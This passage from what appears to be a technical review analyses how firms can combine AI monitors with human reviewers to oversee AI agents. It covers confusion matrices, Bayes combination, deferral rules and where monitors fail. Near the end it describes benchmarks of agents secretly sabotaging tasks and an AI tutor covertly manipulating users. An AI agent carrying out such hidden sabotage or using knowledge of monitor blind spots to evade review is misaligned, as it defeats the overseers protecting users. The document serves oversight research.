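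Solving the three-rater equations exactly provides a second kind of alarm. If the raters' errors are dependent, the solution may contain a probability above 1 or the square root of a negative number, and the firm can then conclude that the errors are not independent. In *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) tried this with three classifiers on 1,000 items from the standard UCI Adult dataset, and the equations had no real solution. Another trio on the same dataset produced no alarm, although the method estimated that 21% of items belonged to a class that actually made up 40%. It also estimated one classifier's accuracy on that class as 80%, when it was 55.5%.

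The example with two AIs would not set off this alarm either, since 94.7% and 70.1% are possible accuracies. Corrada-Emmanuel also treats any irrational number in the solution as a warning, because proportions computed from real counts are always rational. That test is too sensitive to be useful, since an irrational number appeared even in a trial where every accuracy estimate was within 5 points of the truth.

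With a fourth rater, the firm can solve the equations for each group of three and compare the answers, a test of independence proposed in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020). If a second human joined the example, the estimate for the first human would be 70% from the trio with both AIs and 80% from a trio with both humans. The mismatch shows that some raters are dependent, but not which ones, as the table of two explanations showed. In *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) uses such failures to discard unsuitable trios and acknowledges that slight dependence can go undetected.

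### Choosing AIs that err differently

Kohli found that using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Two models from one company had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven companies reduced the panel's worth from 2.18 votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same items. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

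A difference in the type of model may matter more. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared models that labelled texts for social scientists. The decoders, which generate text as chatbots do, made similar mistakes to one another. The encoders, which turn a text into numbers for a classifier to use, produced different patterns of error. But a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggested that Mamba, an alternative architecture, may not add much diversity on its own.

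Li and colleagues chose panel members individually, starting from the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing at most two with judges whose departures from human opinion were less similar. In all eight cases they tested, the panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the variety of its members' departures from human opinion rose by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of the gain may be luck. The selection also used 50 or more human labels for every item, which a firm overseeing agents would rarely have.

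Using less similar AIs would reduce the error in the three-rater formula but not remove it. If the two AIs in the example agreed on 75% of items instead of 90%, the formula would estimate accuracy at 85% for each AI and 75% for the human, when all three are still right 80% of the time.

### Checking against gold items

Gold items reveal the error directly. With 100 of them, the standard error for a rater who is right 80% of the time is 4 points, which is small enough to show that the two AIs are not 95% accurate and to cast serious doubt on the 70% estimate for the human. Kim and colleagues also recommend using true labels to calibrate each AI judge separately for each model it assesses. The labels must not come from another AI, because they may then contain the same mistakes. For this reason, Kohli used an older benchmark instead of its successor, in which AI models had supplied some of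 the reference answers.

In the first example, we can take the shortcut of testing only the AI on gold items and inferring the human's error rates from ordinary actions that both judge. This works because the human and the AIs err independently. Dividing 0.36 by the AI's measured reliability of 0.6 gives the human a reliability of 0.6, which correctly corresponds to 80% accuracy.

The shortcut fails if the human and the AI find the same cases hard. Suppose both have the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as the three overseers above, and 10% of actions are again harmful. Testing the AI on gold items would correctly estimate its sensitivity at 0.60. The firm would then infer from the marks on ordinary actions that the human's sensitivity was 0.76, when it is also 0.60. Testing the human on gold items avoids this error.

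## Combining the overseer's verdict with the AI's probabilities

Premise 5 is that an AI system that knows its overseer's confusion matrix can do better than either of them alone. The most direct way to use the matrix is Bayes' rule, which starts with the AI monitor's probability of harm and raises or lowers it based on the overseer's verdict and error rates. In experiments on photographs, this combination beat both the person and the AI. The method requires roughly correct error rates, calibrated probabilities and independent mistakes, all of which are hard to get in oversight.

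### The combination rule

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, considered one person who gives a single answer and one model that gives a probability for every class. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the true class is k, given the person's answer y and the model's probabilities m, is proportional to

P(y | k, m) × P(k | m)

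Two assumptions turn these factors into numbers the firm has. If the person's mistakes are independent of the model's once the truth is fixed, then m makes no difference to P(y | k, m), which becomes the matrix entry θ(k, y). If the model is calibrated, P(k | m) is simply the probability m(k) that it reported. The result is

P(k | y, m) = m(k) θ(k, y) / Σⱼ m(j) θ(j, y)

This is the expectation step of EM for a single rater, with the monitor's probability for this action in place of the overall prevalence.

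Suppose the monitor gives an action a 0.30 chance of harm, and the reviewer has the usual sensitivity of 0.60 and specificity of 0.95. The probability that the action is harmful and the reviewer marks it safe is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. The probability that it is safe and the reviewer marks it safe is 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. So if the reviewer marks the action safe, the chance of harm is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.665) = 0.15. The table compares this with the result the firm would get if it wrongly believed the reviewer's sensitivity was 0.90.

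| Sensitivity used | Chance of harm after "safe" | Chance of harm after "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (correct) | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 (wrong) | 0.04 | 0.89 |

Overestimating sensitivity mostly distorts the "safe" verdicts. A "safe" mark should multiply the odds of harm by 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42, but the overestimate lowers this factor to 0.11, so the resulting odds are about a quarter of what they should be. A "harmful" mark multiplies the odds by 12, a factor that depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 10% instead of 5%, the factor would be 6.

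The rule also implies that some approvals should barely change the AI's estimate. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. If their specificity were 0.95, their approval would lower the AI's probability of harm only from 0.30 to 0.28.

### What the matrix is worth in an example

Suppose a calibrated monitor gives 200 of 1,000 actions a 30% chance of harm and the other 800 a 5% chance, so 60 actions in the first group and 40 in the second are harmful. Missing a harmful action costs the firm nine times as much as stopping a safe one, so the firm should stop any action with more than a 10% chance of harm. The cost in the table counts each missed harmful action as 9 and each stopped safe action as 1.

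| Who decides | Harmful actions stopped (of 100) | Safe actions stopped (of 900) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 60 | 45 | 405 |
| Monitor alone | 60 | 140 | 500 |
| Combination, correct matrix | 84 | 178 | 322 |
| Combination, sensitivity wrongly put at 0.90 | 60 | 45 | 405 |
| Combination, correct matrix, but reviewer and monitor find the same cases hard | 72 | 178 | 430 |

With the correct matrix, the combination stops all 200 suspicious actions, because each still has a 15% chance of harm even when the reviewer marks it "safe". It also stops any of the other 800 that the reviewer flags. The resulting loss is lower than for the reviewer or the monitor alone, which is called complementarity.

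With sensitivity set at 0.90, the combination clears every action the reviewer marks "safe" and stops every action the reviewer marks "harmful", so the monitor adds nothing.

In the last row, the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions that the monitor flags as suspicious and 30% of those it doesn't. Overall sensitivity is still 0.60, so the matrix is correct, and the monitor is still calibrated. Only the independence assumption is false, and that makes the combination slightly worse than the reviewer alone.

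### The 2021 experiments

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of images that online workers had sorted into categories. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. ImageNet-16H has 16 classes, with about 7,200 images at each of four levels of distortion. For every image they drew one person's answer at random. They fitted the matrix and the calibration on 70% of the images, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 random splits. The models were image classifiers, now many generations old. The table gives error rates in per cent.

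| Images and model | Person | Model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, weakest of four models | 4.6 | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10H, strongest of four models | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, least distorted, VGG-19 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, most distorted, VGG-19 | 39.8 | 22.1 | 19.6 |

The combination beat both the person and the model in all twelve pairings of model and image set, including those where the person was much better or much worse than the model. Its gain over the better of the two was smallest on the most distorted images.

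The model's probabilities were essential. When Kerrigan and colleagues kept only the model's top answer and fitted confusion matrices for both the model and the person, the combination did little or no better on CIFAR-10H than the better of the two alone. A top answer without a probability doesn't show which cases the model is uncertain about, and the person's answer should count most in those cases.

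Another experiment varied a classifier's confidence without changing any of its answers, then combined its probabilities with a person's verdict. When the classifier was overconfident, the combination's error rate approached the classifier's, because the person's verdict could rarely overturn it. When it was underconfident, the error rate approached the person's. The combination did better with the calibrated classifier than with either of these versions, so a model's usefulness in the combination doesn't depend on its accuracy alone.

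Kerrigan and colleagues support this with a theorem, but it doesn't cover most overseers. The theorem gives a lower bound on the combination's accuracy in terms of the odds that each partner puts on the correct class. Its proof requires that the overseer's chances of giving a particular answer, summed over the possible true classes, total at most 1. The firm's reviewer says "safe" for 95% of safe actions and 40% of harmful ones, which sums to 1.35. If the monitor gives a safe action an 80% chance of harm and the reviewer marks it safe, the combination should be correct according to the theorem, but the rule gives a 63% chance of harm. With two classes, the bound holds in general only if sensitivity equals specificity.

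### Ten labelled items

According to the 2021 paper, ten labelled images are enough to fit the combination. On CIFAR-10H, a combination fitted on very few images had a lower error rate than either the human or the AI alone, and its probabilities were about as well calibrated with ten labelled images as with 5,000.

Ten images are too few to estimate a person's error pattern, however. A confusion matrix for ten classes has 90 free entries, and ten images give about one example per class, so the estimate comes mostly from the prior. The prior assumes that the person is about as accurate as the classifier was on its training images, that this accuracy is the same for every class, and that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. This was a good guess for online workers naming animals and vehicles. The experiment therefore shows that a rough guess at a competent person's accuracy is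 good enough when the classes are balanced and the model's probabilities are informative.

In oversight, the same prior could be badly wrong. Ten randomly chosen actions would include about one harmful action, so the estimate of the reviewer's sensitivity would come almost entirely from the prior, under which the reviewer is as good at catching harm as at passing safe actions. If both rates were set at 0.90, a "safe" mark would lower a 0.30 chance of harm to 0.05 instead of 0.15. A firm needs a separate prior for each row of the matrix and a few dozen planted harmful actions to correct the prior for the harmful row.

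*PLACO* (2026) builds on the same approach for teams of several people and a model. It estimates each person's confusion matrix from a reserved set of labelled items, using the same kind of Dirichlet prior. It then uses the matrices and the model's probabilities to predict what each person would answer, so that only some of them need to be asked.

A second theorem in the 2021 paper links the combination's error to the matrix's error. Before the rule divides by the total, it multiplies a matrix entry by a probability. Under conditional independence, the expected error in that product for the true class is at most

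(sum of the absolute errors in all matrix entries) + (the model's calibration error)

The combined probabilities therefore converge to the right values if both the matrix and the calibration do. If the overseer's sensitivity is estimated at 0.90 when it is really 0.60, and everything else is correct, the bound is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is too loose to be useful. A tighter expression in the proof weights each class by its prevalence and gives at most 0.03 when a tenth of actions are harmful. But that figure is an average over all actions, most of which are safe. For the action with a 0.30 chance of harm, the same mistake lowers the estimate from 0.15 to 0.04.

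### Estimating a lone reviewer's matrix without true labels

A lone reviewer's marks can't determine the matrix, but calibrated probabilities can supply the missing information. Take all the actions to which the monitor gives a probability p. A share p of them are harmful, so the reviewer should flag a share

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

The flag rate is a straight line in p. It equals the false-alarm rate at p = 0 and the sensitivity at p = 1. If the firm's reviewer flags 7.75% of the actions with p = 0.05 and 49% of those with p = 0.80, the slope is 0.4125 / 0.75 = 0.55. The false-alarm rate is then 0.0775 − 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.05, and the sensitivity is 0.05 + 0.55 = 0.60. The firm can calculate both without checking any actions. With K classes, it needs at least K groups of actions whose lists of probabilities are not weighted sums of one another.

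The same relation appears throughout work on mislabelled training data. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses it in reverse, inverting a known matrix of error rates to turn probabilities of noisy labels into probabilities of true ones. *Learning Confident Classifiers in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) applies it to each annotator separately and lets the matrix vary from item to item. The firm's calculation would fail with a matrix that varies this way, because the line is straight only if the error rates are the same at every p.

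When harm is rare, the estimate is imprecise because few actions have a high p. Suppose the monitor gives 900 actions a 5% chance of harm and 100 actions a 55% chance. The firm has to extend the line from 0.55 to 1 to estimate the sensitivity, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.09. The 1,000 marks estimate sensitivity about as precisely as 29 planted harmful actions would, even though 100 of the 1,000 actions are harmful.

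The monitor's calibration matters just as much. Suppose it is overconfident and reports 5%, 30% and 80% when the true chances of harm are 19%, 40% and 67%. A line through the outer two points would put the reviewer's sensitivity at 0.49 and the false-alarm rate at 0.135. The reviewer would flag 26.8% of the middle group where the line predicts 24.1%. This gap is evidence of miscalibration, but the firm would need thousands of actions to detect it. Some kinds of miscalibration would produce no gap at all. If the true chance of harm were always half of what the monitor reported, the points would still lie on a straight line, and the estimated sensitivity would be 0.325.

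Kerrigan and colleagues use the bend in a version of their method that needs no true labels. They assume that a single number, the temperature, can correct the model's confidence by making all its probabilities more or less extreme. Their EM algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Use the combination rule, with the current matrix and temperature, to compute the probability of each class for every item.
2. Re-estimate the matrix by weighted counting, as in ordinary EM, and choose the temperature that best fits the new class probabilities.

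They call this an extension of the Dawid–Skene model in which calibration replaces the AI's confusion matrix. On their images, the combination it learned outperformed both the human and the AI, though it needed more human answers than the version with true labels. It still can't correct a monitor that reports twice the true chance of harm, because it calibrates with a single temperature.

Dependent mistakes are the bigger danger in oversight, as they are for the classifier method of Raykar and colleagues. Suppose nine in ten of the harmful actions that the monitor puts at 80% are blatant, but only one in ten of those it puts at 5%. If the overseer catches 90% of blatant harm and 30% of subtle harm, the line would give a sensitivity of 0.85, while the true sensitivity for an even mix of the two is 0.60. A firm that uses this method should check the result against planted examples of subtle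 harm.

### What a single verdict leaves out

A matrix describes how a person answers on average, but the person may know much more about a particular case. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to that knowledge. The paper calls a predictor calibrated with respect to a grouping of cases if its probability matches the frequency within each group. A monitor might be calibrated for groups based on the type of command, and a reviewer for groups based on what the engineer was trying to do. The paper assumes that the reviewer has a well-calibrated probability in mind but reports only a verdict, drawn at random with that probability.

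The paper proves that the combination rule keeps the monitor's calibration if the two groupings are independent given the true label, but that it doesn't keep the reviewer's. Suppose the monitor gives 200 actions a 30% chance of harm, and the reviewer can tell that they are of two kinds, with 100 of each. Half of the first kind are harmful, and a tenth of the second. The reviewer flags 50% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Using the reviewer's confusion matrix for these actions, the rule puts the chance of harm at 0.43 for every flagged action and 0.24 for every action marked safe, whichever kind it is.

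These figures are right on average but wrong for each kind of action, since the true chances are 0.50 and 0.10 regardless of the verdict. The proof likewise relies on the fact that actions from both groups can have the same monitor probability and verdict. Any rule that uses only those two inputs, however flexible, must treat such actions alike. Nalisnick and colleagues simulated the best possible combination of a verdict and a model's probabilities, and found no calibration error within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 9 percentage points when the person and model used overlapping information and 14 points when they used separate information.

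If the monitor already uses everything the reviewer can see, its probability is the best available estimate, and the reviewer's verdict adds no information. The rule would still raise 0.30 to 0.84 after a "harmful" mark, although the chance of harm remains 0.30, because it counts the same evidence twice. This double counting becomes more likely as monitors improve. It doesn't arise when the reviewer knows something the monitor can't observe, such as what a colleague asked for in a meeting.

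Nalisnick and colleagues tested this prediction by changing a classifier's confidence step by step and combining each version with the same human answers. On ImageNet-16H, where people and the classifier saw the same images, the best-calibrated classifier never gave the best combination. They also used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, with four classifiers standing in for human experts. There, the best-calibrated image classifier gave the best combination only with the expert that saw just the patient's age, sex and the lesion's position, and not with the three that also used images. They repeated the test with random mistakes and with biases towards one diagnosis, and the prediction held in 55 of 56 comparisons.

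This doesn't contradict the 2021 finding that calibration helps. Correcting an overconfident model can improve the combination even if another level of confidence would be better still. The 2021 figures also suggest some double counting. Given the true label, people's and models' answers were nearly independent on CIFAR-10H, but they became more dependent as the ImageNet-16H images grew more distorted. As distortion increased, the calibration error of the combination with VGG-19 also rose, from 4.0 to 8.5 percentage points. Adjusting the combined probabilities with a second temperature reduced the error on the most distorted images to 4.5 points.

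That second adjustment is a cheap safeguard for a firm with gold items, because it applies to the final probability instead of the monitor's. A more thorough one is to treat the combination as a regression. In terms of log-odds, the rule for two classes is

log-odds of harm = log-odds from the monitor + a constant for the verdict

The constant is −0.87 when the firm's reviewer says "safe" and 2.48 when the reviewer says "harmful". Kerrigan and colleagues point out that their rule is a special case of logistic regression. A firm can therefore use gold items to estimate the constants and a weight for the monitor's log-odds, which reduces double counting. Regression did better than the rule on ImageNet-16H, but only with several hundred labelled images.

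### Asking the overseer how sure they are

The combination can recover some of the lost knowledge if the reviewer reports more than a verdict. Suppose the firm lets reviewers mark an action "safe" or "safe, but unsure". The reviewer who passes 40% of harmful actions might mark 10% of them "safe" and 30% "safe, but unsure", and might mark 85% of safe actions "safe" and 10% "safe, but unsure". A confident "safe" would then lower a 0.30 chance of harm to 0.05, and a hesitant one would raise it to 0.56. Treating the two alike gives 0.15 for both. The model needs only an extra column in the confusion matrix, which the firm also has to estimate.

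*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a fuller model that includes confidence ratings (low, medium or high) and drops the independence assumption. For each image, the person and the machine each have a hidden score for every possible label, and the model estimates how strongly these scores are correlated. On 4,800 distorted images, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines.

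Under their formula, combining two partners who are equally good at separating right labels from wrong ones multiplies that ability by √(2 / (1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. The factor is 1.20 for a person and a machine, but only 1.08 for two people. The formula also implies that a weaker partner adds nothing if its ability is exactly ρ times the stronger one's, so at a correlation of 0.4, a person with 40% of the machine's ability would not help. Steyvers and colleagues did find that pairing people with AlexNet, the weakest classifier they discuss, sometimes did worse than pairing two people.

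More recently, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used logistic regression to combine answers from neuroscientists and language models, weighting each answer by confidence. The task was to choose which of two versions of a study's abstract had the real results. The three models were slightly more accurate than the experts, yet adding a person improved every team made up only of models. When the regression left out confidence, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams without one. In a task with distorted images, leaving out confidence made no difference.

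The models were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Yáñez and colleagues avoided stronger ones because a far better partner may leave no room for improvement. The result supports premise 5 for partners of similar ability, but it is weak evidence about today's monitors. The regression also uses known answers to set its weights.

### Matching a new overseer to a profile

All these methods need data on the particular person, which a firm lacks for a new reviewer. Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *L2CU*, a method whose name stands for "learning to complement unseen users", sort existing annotators into a few profiles and train an AI partner for each one. The method has five steps:

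1. **Consensus labels.** CROWDLAB estimates the correct label for each training item from the annotators' answers and a classifier.
2. **Profiles.** For each annotator with at least 20 answers in every class, the method collects 20 answers per class and groups annotators whose lists look alike. It then estimates one confusion matrix per group from the consensus labels.
3. **Generated labels.** Each annotator has judged only some of the items, so the method draws extra answers at random from the profile's matrix.
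4. **One model per profile.** A neural network learns to predict the consensus label from the item and one of these answers. A second, smaller part of the training goal rewards predictions that, passed through the profile's matrix, would reproduce the answer.
5. **Matching.** A new user labels a small set of items with known answers, and a classifier assigns the user to the nearest profile. The user gets the matching model only if the AI on its own is more accurate than the user on those items.

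Pitawela and colleagues tested the method on image sets labeled by real annotators. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-10H contain everyday objects, Fashion-MNIST-H contains clothing, and Chaoyang contains medical tissue samples. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Image set | Test users | User alone | With matched profile | Without profiles | With a wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 80 | 83.6 | 98.9 | 91.8 | 92 |
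| CIFAR-10H | 2,022 | 94.0 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90 |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 182 | 66.2 | 87.8 | 85.4 | 84 |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 85.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 89 |

Every test user improved with a matched profile. Without profiles, 11 of the 80 users on CIFAR-10N and 73 of the 2,022 on CIFAR-10H did not improve. These gains are large, but larger than a firm could expect.

The main problem is that the test users' answers were simulated. Pitawela and colleagues estimated a confusion matrix for each test user and generated that user's test answers from it. A simulated user's mistakes therefore depend only on the true class, and given that class they are independent of the AI's mistakes. The test assumes premises 1 and 4, so it can't show what happens when the same items are hard for both a person and an AI.

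Improving on the user alone is also a weak test. The method accepts only users whom the AI already outperforms, so an AI that ignored the user would pass. Comparing with the AI alone would be fairer, but the main results leave that out. A breakdown of the decisions on CIFAR-10H implies that the AI alone was right 97.1% of the time, so combining added about 2 points. For the other three datasets, the breakdown implies user accuracies that contradict the main results. On Fashion-MNIST-H, for example, it implies that users were right 88.8% of the time, while the main results give 66.2%, so it can't show how much combining added there.

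The evidence for distinct profiles is weak. Pitawela and colleagues chose the number of profiles with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.01 for CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-10H, and 0.09 for Fashion-MNIST-H. Chaoyang scored 0.99, but it has only three annotators and three profiles. On CIFAR-10H, their method without profiles was less accurate than either the users or the AI alone. A well-trained combination should at least match the more accurate of the two, so part of the apparent benefit of profiles may come from comparison with a poor baseline.

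Pitawela and colleagues say the method doesn't need true labels. That is correct for training, but matching requires each new user to label items with known answers, 200 for the ten-class sets and 80 for Chaoyang. For a reviewer who only marks actions safe or harmful, the same rule of 20 per class would mean 20 safe and 20 harmful items. A firm could also use those 20 harmful items to estimate the reviewer's sensitivity directly, with a standard error of about 0.11. A profile could then improve that estimate, as partial pooling does, if the firm has enough reviewers to form profiles. The second step also needs 20 harmful cases from every existing reviewer, or about 2,000 judged actions each if 1% are harmful.

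## Deciding whether the human or the AI should judge

The Bayes combination requires the overseer's verdict on every action, which few firms can afford. A deferral rule sends the human only the cases where a verdict is worth having and leaves the rest to the AI. Premise 5 depends on whether such a rule improves results on realistic tasks, and Premise 6 on whether the confusion matrix still describes the overseer once the rule is in use.

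### The deferral rule

If the firm wants as many correct decisions as possible, the human should decide whenever the human's chance of being right is higher than the AI's. For a calibrated AI, the chance of being right is its top probability. The human's chance is an average of the matrix's diagonal entries, weighted by the AI's probabilities m(k):

P(human is right) = Σₖ m(k) θ(k, k)

The firm's reviewer has sensitivity 0.60 and specificity 0.95, so when the monitor assigns probability p to harm, the reviewer is right with probability 0.60p + 0.95(1 − p). At p = 0.30, the reviewer is right 84.5% of the time and the monitor's best guess, "safe", is right 70% of the time, so the reviewer should decide. At p = 0.05, the reviewer is right 93% of the time and the monitor 95%, so the monitor should decide.

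The reviewer and the monitor are equally good at p = 0.077 and p = 0.70, and the reviewer is better in between. These are also the limits between which the reviewer's verdict is strong enough to overturn the monitor's opinion under Bayes' rule. Combining the two therefore always gives the reviewer's answer between the limits and the monitor's answer outside them. So with two classes, deferring to whichever is better leads to the same decisions as combining every verdict, and the reviewer can skip the actions where a verdict would change nothing.

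Getting the most decisions right can still be the wrong goal. In the earlier example, the monitor gives 200 of 1,000 actions a 30% chance of harm and the other 800 a 5% chance. The rule hands the 200 to the reviewer and gets 92.9% of all decisions right, compared with 91.5% for the reviewer alone and 90% for the monitor alone. But it stops only 36 of the 100 harmful actions, while the reviewer alone would have stopped 60.

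Comparing expected losses fixes this. If missing a harmful action has a loss of 9 and wrongly stopping a safe one has a loss of 1, the best choice reverses at both probabilities.

| Monitor's probability of harm | Expected cost if the reviewer decides | Expected cost if the monitor decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.45 (lets it run) | Reviewer |
| 0.30 | 1.12 | 0.70 (stops it) | Monitor |
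| 0.80 | 2.89 | 0.20 (stops it) | Monitor |

The reviewer should now decide when p is between 0.009 and 0.21. This version stops 84 of the 100 harmful actions, the same as the full combination, but the reviewer reads 800 actions instead of 1,000. If the firm mistakenly estimated the reviewer's sensitivity as 0.90, it would also give the reviewer the 200 suspicious actions, and the reviewer would let 24 harmful ones through.

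By the same arithmetic, handing an action to a reviewer saves most when the monitor's estimate is 10%, the threshold between stopping the action and letting it run. The saving is 0.50 at 10%, 0.22 at 5% and 0.04 at 20%. A firm with too few reviewers should start with the actions near 10% and work outwards.

### How finely the rule must know who is better

A rule based on one matrix treats all actions with the same monitor probability alike. Nalisnick and colleagues worked out when that is good enough. They consider a rule that compares an estimate of the human's chance of being right with the AI's top probability. The estimate is calibrated for some grouping of cases, meaning that it equals the human's real success rate in each group. They prove that, ignoring ties, the rule makes the fewest possible errors if and only if no group mixes cases where the human is better with cases where the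 AI is better.

Suppose the monitor gives each of 400 actions a 30% chance of harm, and 30% are in fact harmful among both the 300 that change databases and the 100 that change network settings. The reviewer, a database engineer, is right on 95% of the database actions and 53% of the network actions, or 84.5% overall. A rule based only on the overall figure sends all 400 to the reviewer, who gets 338 right. A rule that also uses the type of action leaves the network actions to the monitor, which gets 70% of them right by treating them all as harmless, and the total rises to 355. Learning that the reviewer is even better on some database commands than on others wouldn't help, since the reviewer should decide all of them anyway.

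The theorem implies that the more specialised an overseer's knowledge is, the more complex the boundary between their cases and the AI's, and the more information the rule needs to find it. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a rule could contain so much of the overseer's knowledge that the overseer became unnecessary.

The rule may also be unable to learn the boundary at all, because the human relies on information that the system doesn't have. Suppose that for a fifth of the actions at 30%, the reviewer was in the meeting where a colleague asked for the change, and is right on 99% of these. On the rest, the reviewer is right 60% of the time. The reviewer's average is 67.8%, below the monitor's 70%, so the best available rule never asks the reviewer. A rule that could use the meeting information would be right 75.8% of the time. The paper also shows that this loss disappears only if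 the human's hidden knowledge never changes which partner is better. The Bayes combination avoids this problem because it collects the human's verdict every time. A firm that can't afford that could let reviewers skim a list of one-line summaries and claim the actions they know something about.

### Several experts and a limit on their time

Most firms have more than one reviewer, so the rule must also choose among them. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network, the gating model, to make that choice. With M reviewers, it has 2M + 1 options for each item: the AI alone, one reviewer alone, or the AI together with one reviewer. If it picks a joint decision, another network combines the AI's probabilities with the reviewer's answer.

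The method lets the firm set the coverage, which is the share of items that the AI decides alone. During training, the system pays a penalty of

[max(0, ε − c)]²

where ε is the target coverage and c is the average probability that the gating model gives to "AI alone". The weight on the penalty grows as training goes on, so the system learns first to be accurate and then to stay within the limit. Without the penalty it would almost always ask a person, since the experts in these tasks usually beat the AI. Earlier methods put a price on asking a person, and small changes in that price often sent coverage to 0% or 100%.

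The training needs no true labels. It uses consensus labels from CROWDLAB, which weighs annotators' votes against a classifier's probabilities, and drops items whose consensus label has a quality score of 0.5 or less. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with five others on image classification and scored each by its average accuracy over all levels of coverage. On four tests with labels from real experts, such as pathologists and radiologists, the method beat the best competitor by 1.0 to 2.8 percentage points. The gain was 7.7 points on a set of everyday objects with simulated experts, where choosing the right expert clearly helped because each was reliable on only about a third of the categories.

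Oversight differs from these tests in important ways. The method learns each expert's strengths from many items that all the experts have labelled, and firms rarely have such data. It also needs roughly balanced classes, but harmful actions are rare. Mistakes that most experts share can end up in the consensus labels, and the system then learns to repeat them. The tests used coverage targets from 0% to 80%. If less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, as at the leading developers, coverage is above 99.99%, and the quality of the system depends almost entirely on which few cases it sends to humans.

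### Gains on fact-checking

The clearest success for deferral comes from Jain and colleagues, who had people and an AI rater judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users were accurate. Careful human raters had supplied the reference labels. The AI rater searched the web and produced 50 answers per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that matched the most common one.

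| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| People when the AI's confidence is 62% or less, otherwise the AI | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

The rule passed 280 sentences to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the human majority was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold after seeing results on the same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated.

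They used no confusion matrix, and one might have misled them. When a group of raters is equally accurate on both classes, the deferral rule hands them any case where the AI's confidence is below the group's accuracy, here 80.6%. Yet the gains appeared at thresholds below 74%. Sentences that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, whose accuracy fell by about nine points on the 280 they received. A firm can guard against this by measuring its overseer's accuracy separately for each band of AI confidence, which is a simple way to get the finer groups that the theorem calls for.

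### A broader test with smaller gains

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, published in May 2026, tested the same idea on many tasks, not only fact-checking. Its 1,886 items came from nine sources and covered expert knowledge, factual questions, long documents, reasoning puzzles and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. GPT-5-mini served as the AI judge, answering each item 20 times and stating its confidence. Three to five people answered each item without help, and 420 participants remained after attention checks. The researchers left one source out of the deferral tests because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They set the thresholds on 40% of the remaining items and tested on the other 952.

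GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test items and the human majority on 49.9%. The best deferral rules scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or four items, better than GPT-5-mini alone. Three of those four items were factual search questions, where accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, about the same gain that Jain and colleagues found before adding any help. The study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the overall gain can't be distinguished from zero.

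People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have gained little over the AI alone, scoring about 78%. The rules found few of those items and left 93% to 99% of decisions to the AI. On the three deception sources, which are closest to oversight, the AI's confidence did not help predict whether it was right. A correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only about half the time. Recalibration cannot fix this because the confidence scores contain no useful signal to rescale, so a rule that relies on them can do no better than assign all of a source's items to either the human or the AI.

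One of these sources, SHADE-Arena, contains records of AI agents that may be secretly carrying out a harmful side task. GPT-5-mini judged 59.4% of the 106 records correctly. Since 71 of them were deceptive, always answering "suspicious" would have scored 67%. The human majority scored 42.2% on the test records.

Even so, the mistakes there followed a pattern that a better rule might use. People caught behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine steps, such as a wrong amount in an allocation. In another source, where an AI tutor secretly tried to manipulate a user, people noticed attempts to get somebody's email address and the AI noticed suspicious links. Grouping cases by the kind of threat would separate the strengths of people and the AI much better than confidence does. The evidence is a few dozen disagreements that the researchers read after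 the fact, so the pattern still needs testing on new cases.

The study also tested ways to help people on the 191 items where the AI was least confident. One group saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group, the AI split the question into smaller ones, asked people to answer the ones it was unsure of, and then assembled the final answer. The table gives the percentage of individual answers that were correct on the 122 test items from this set.

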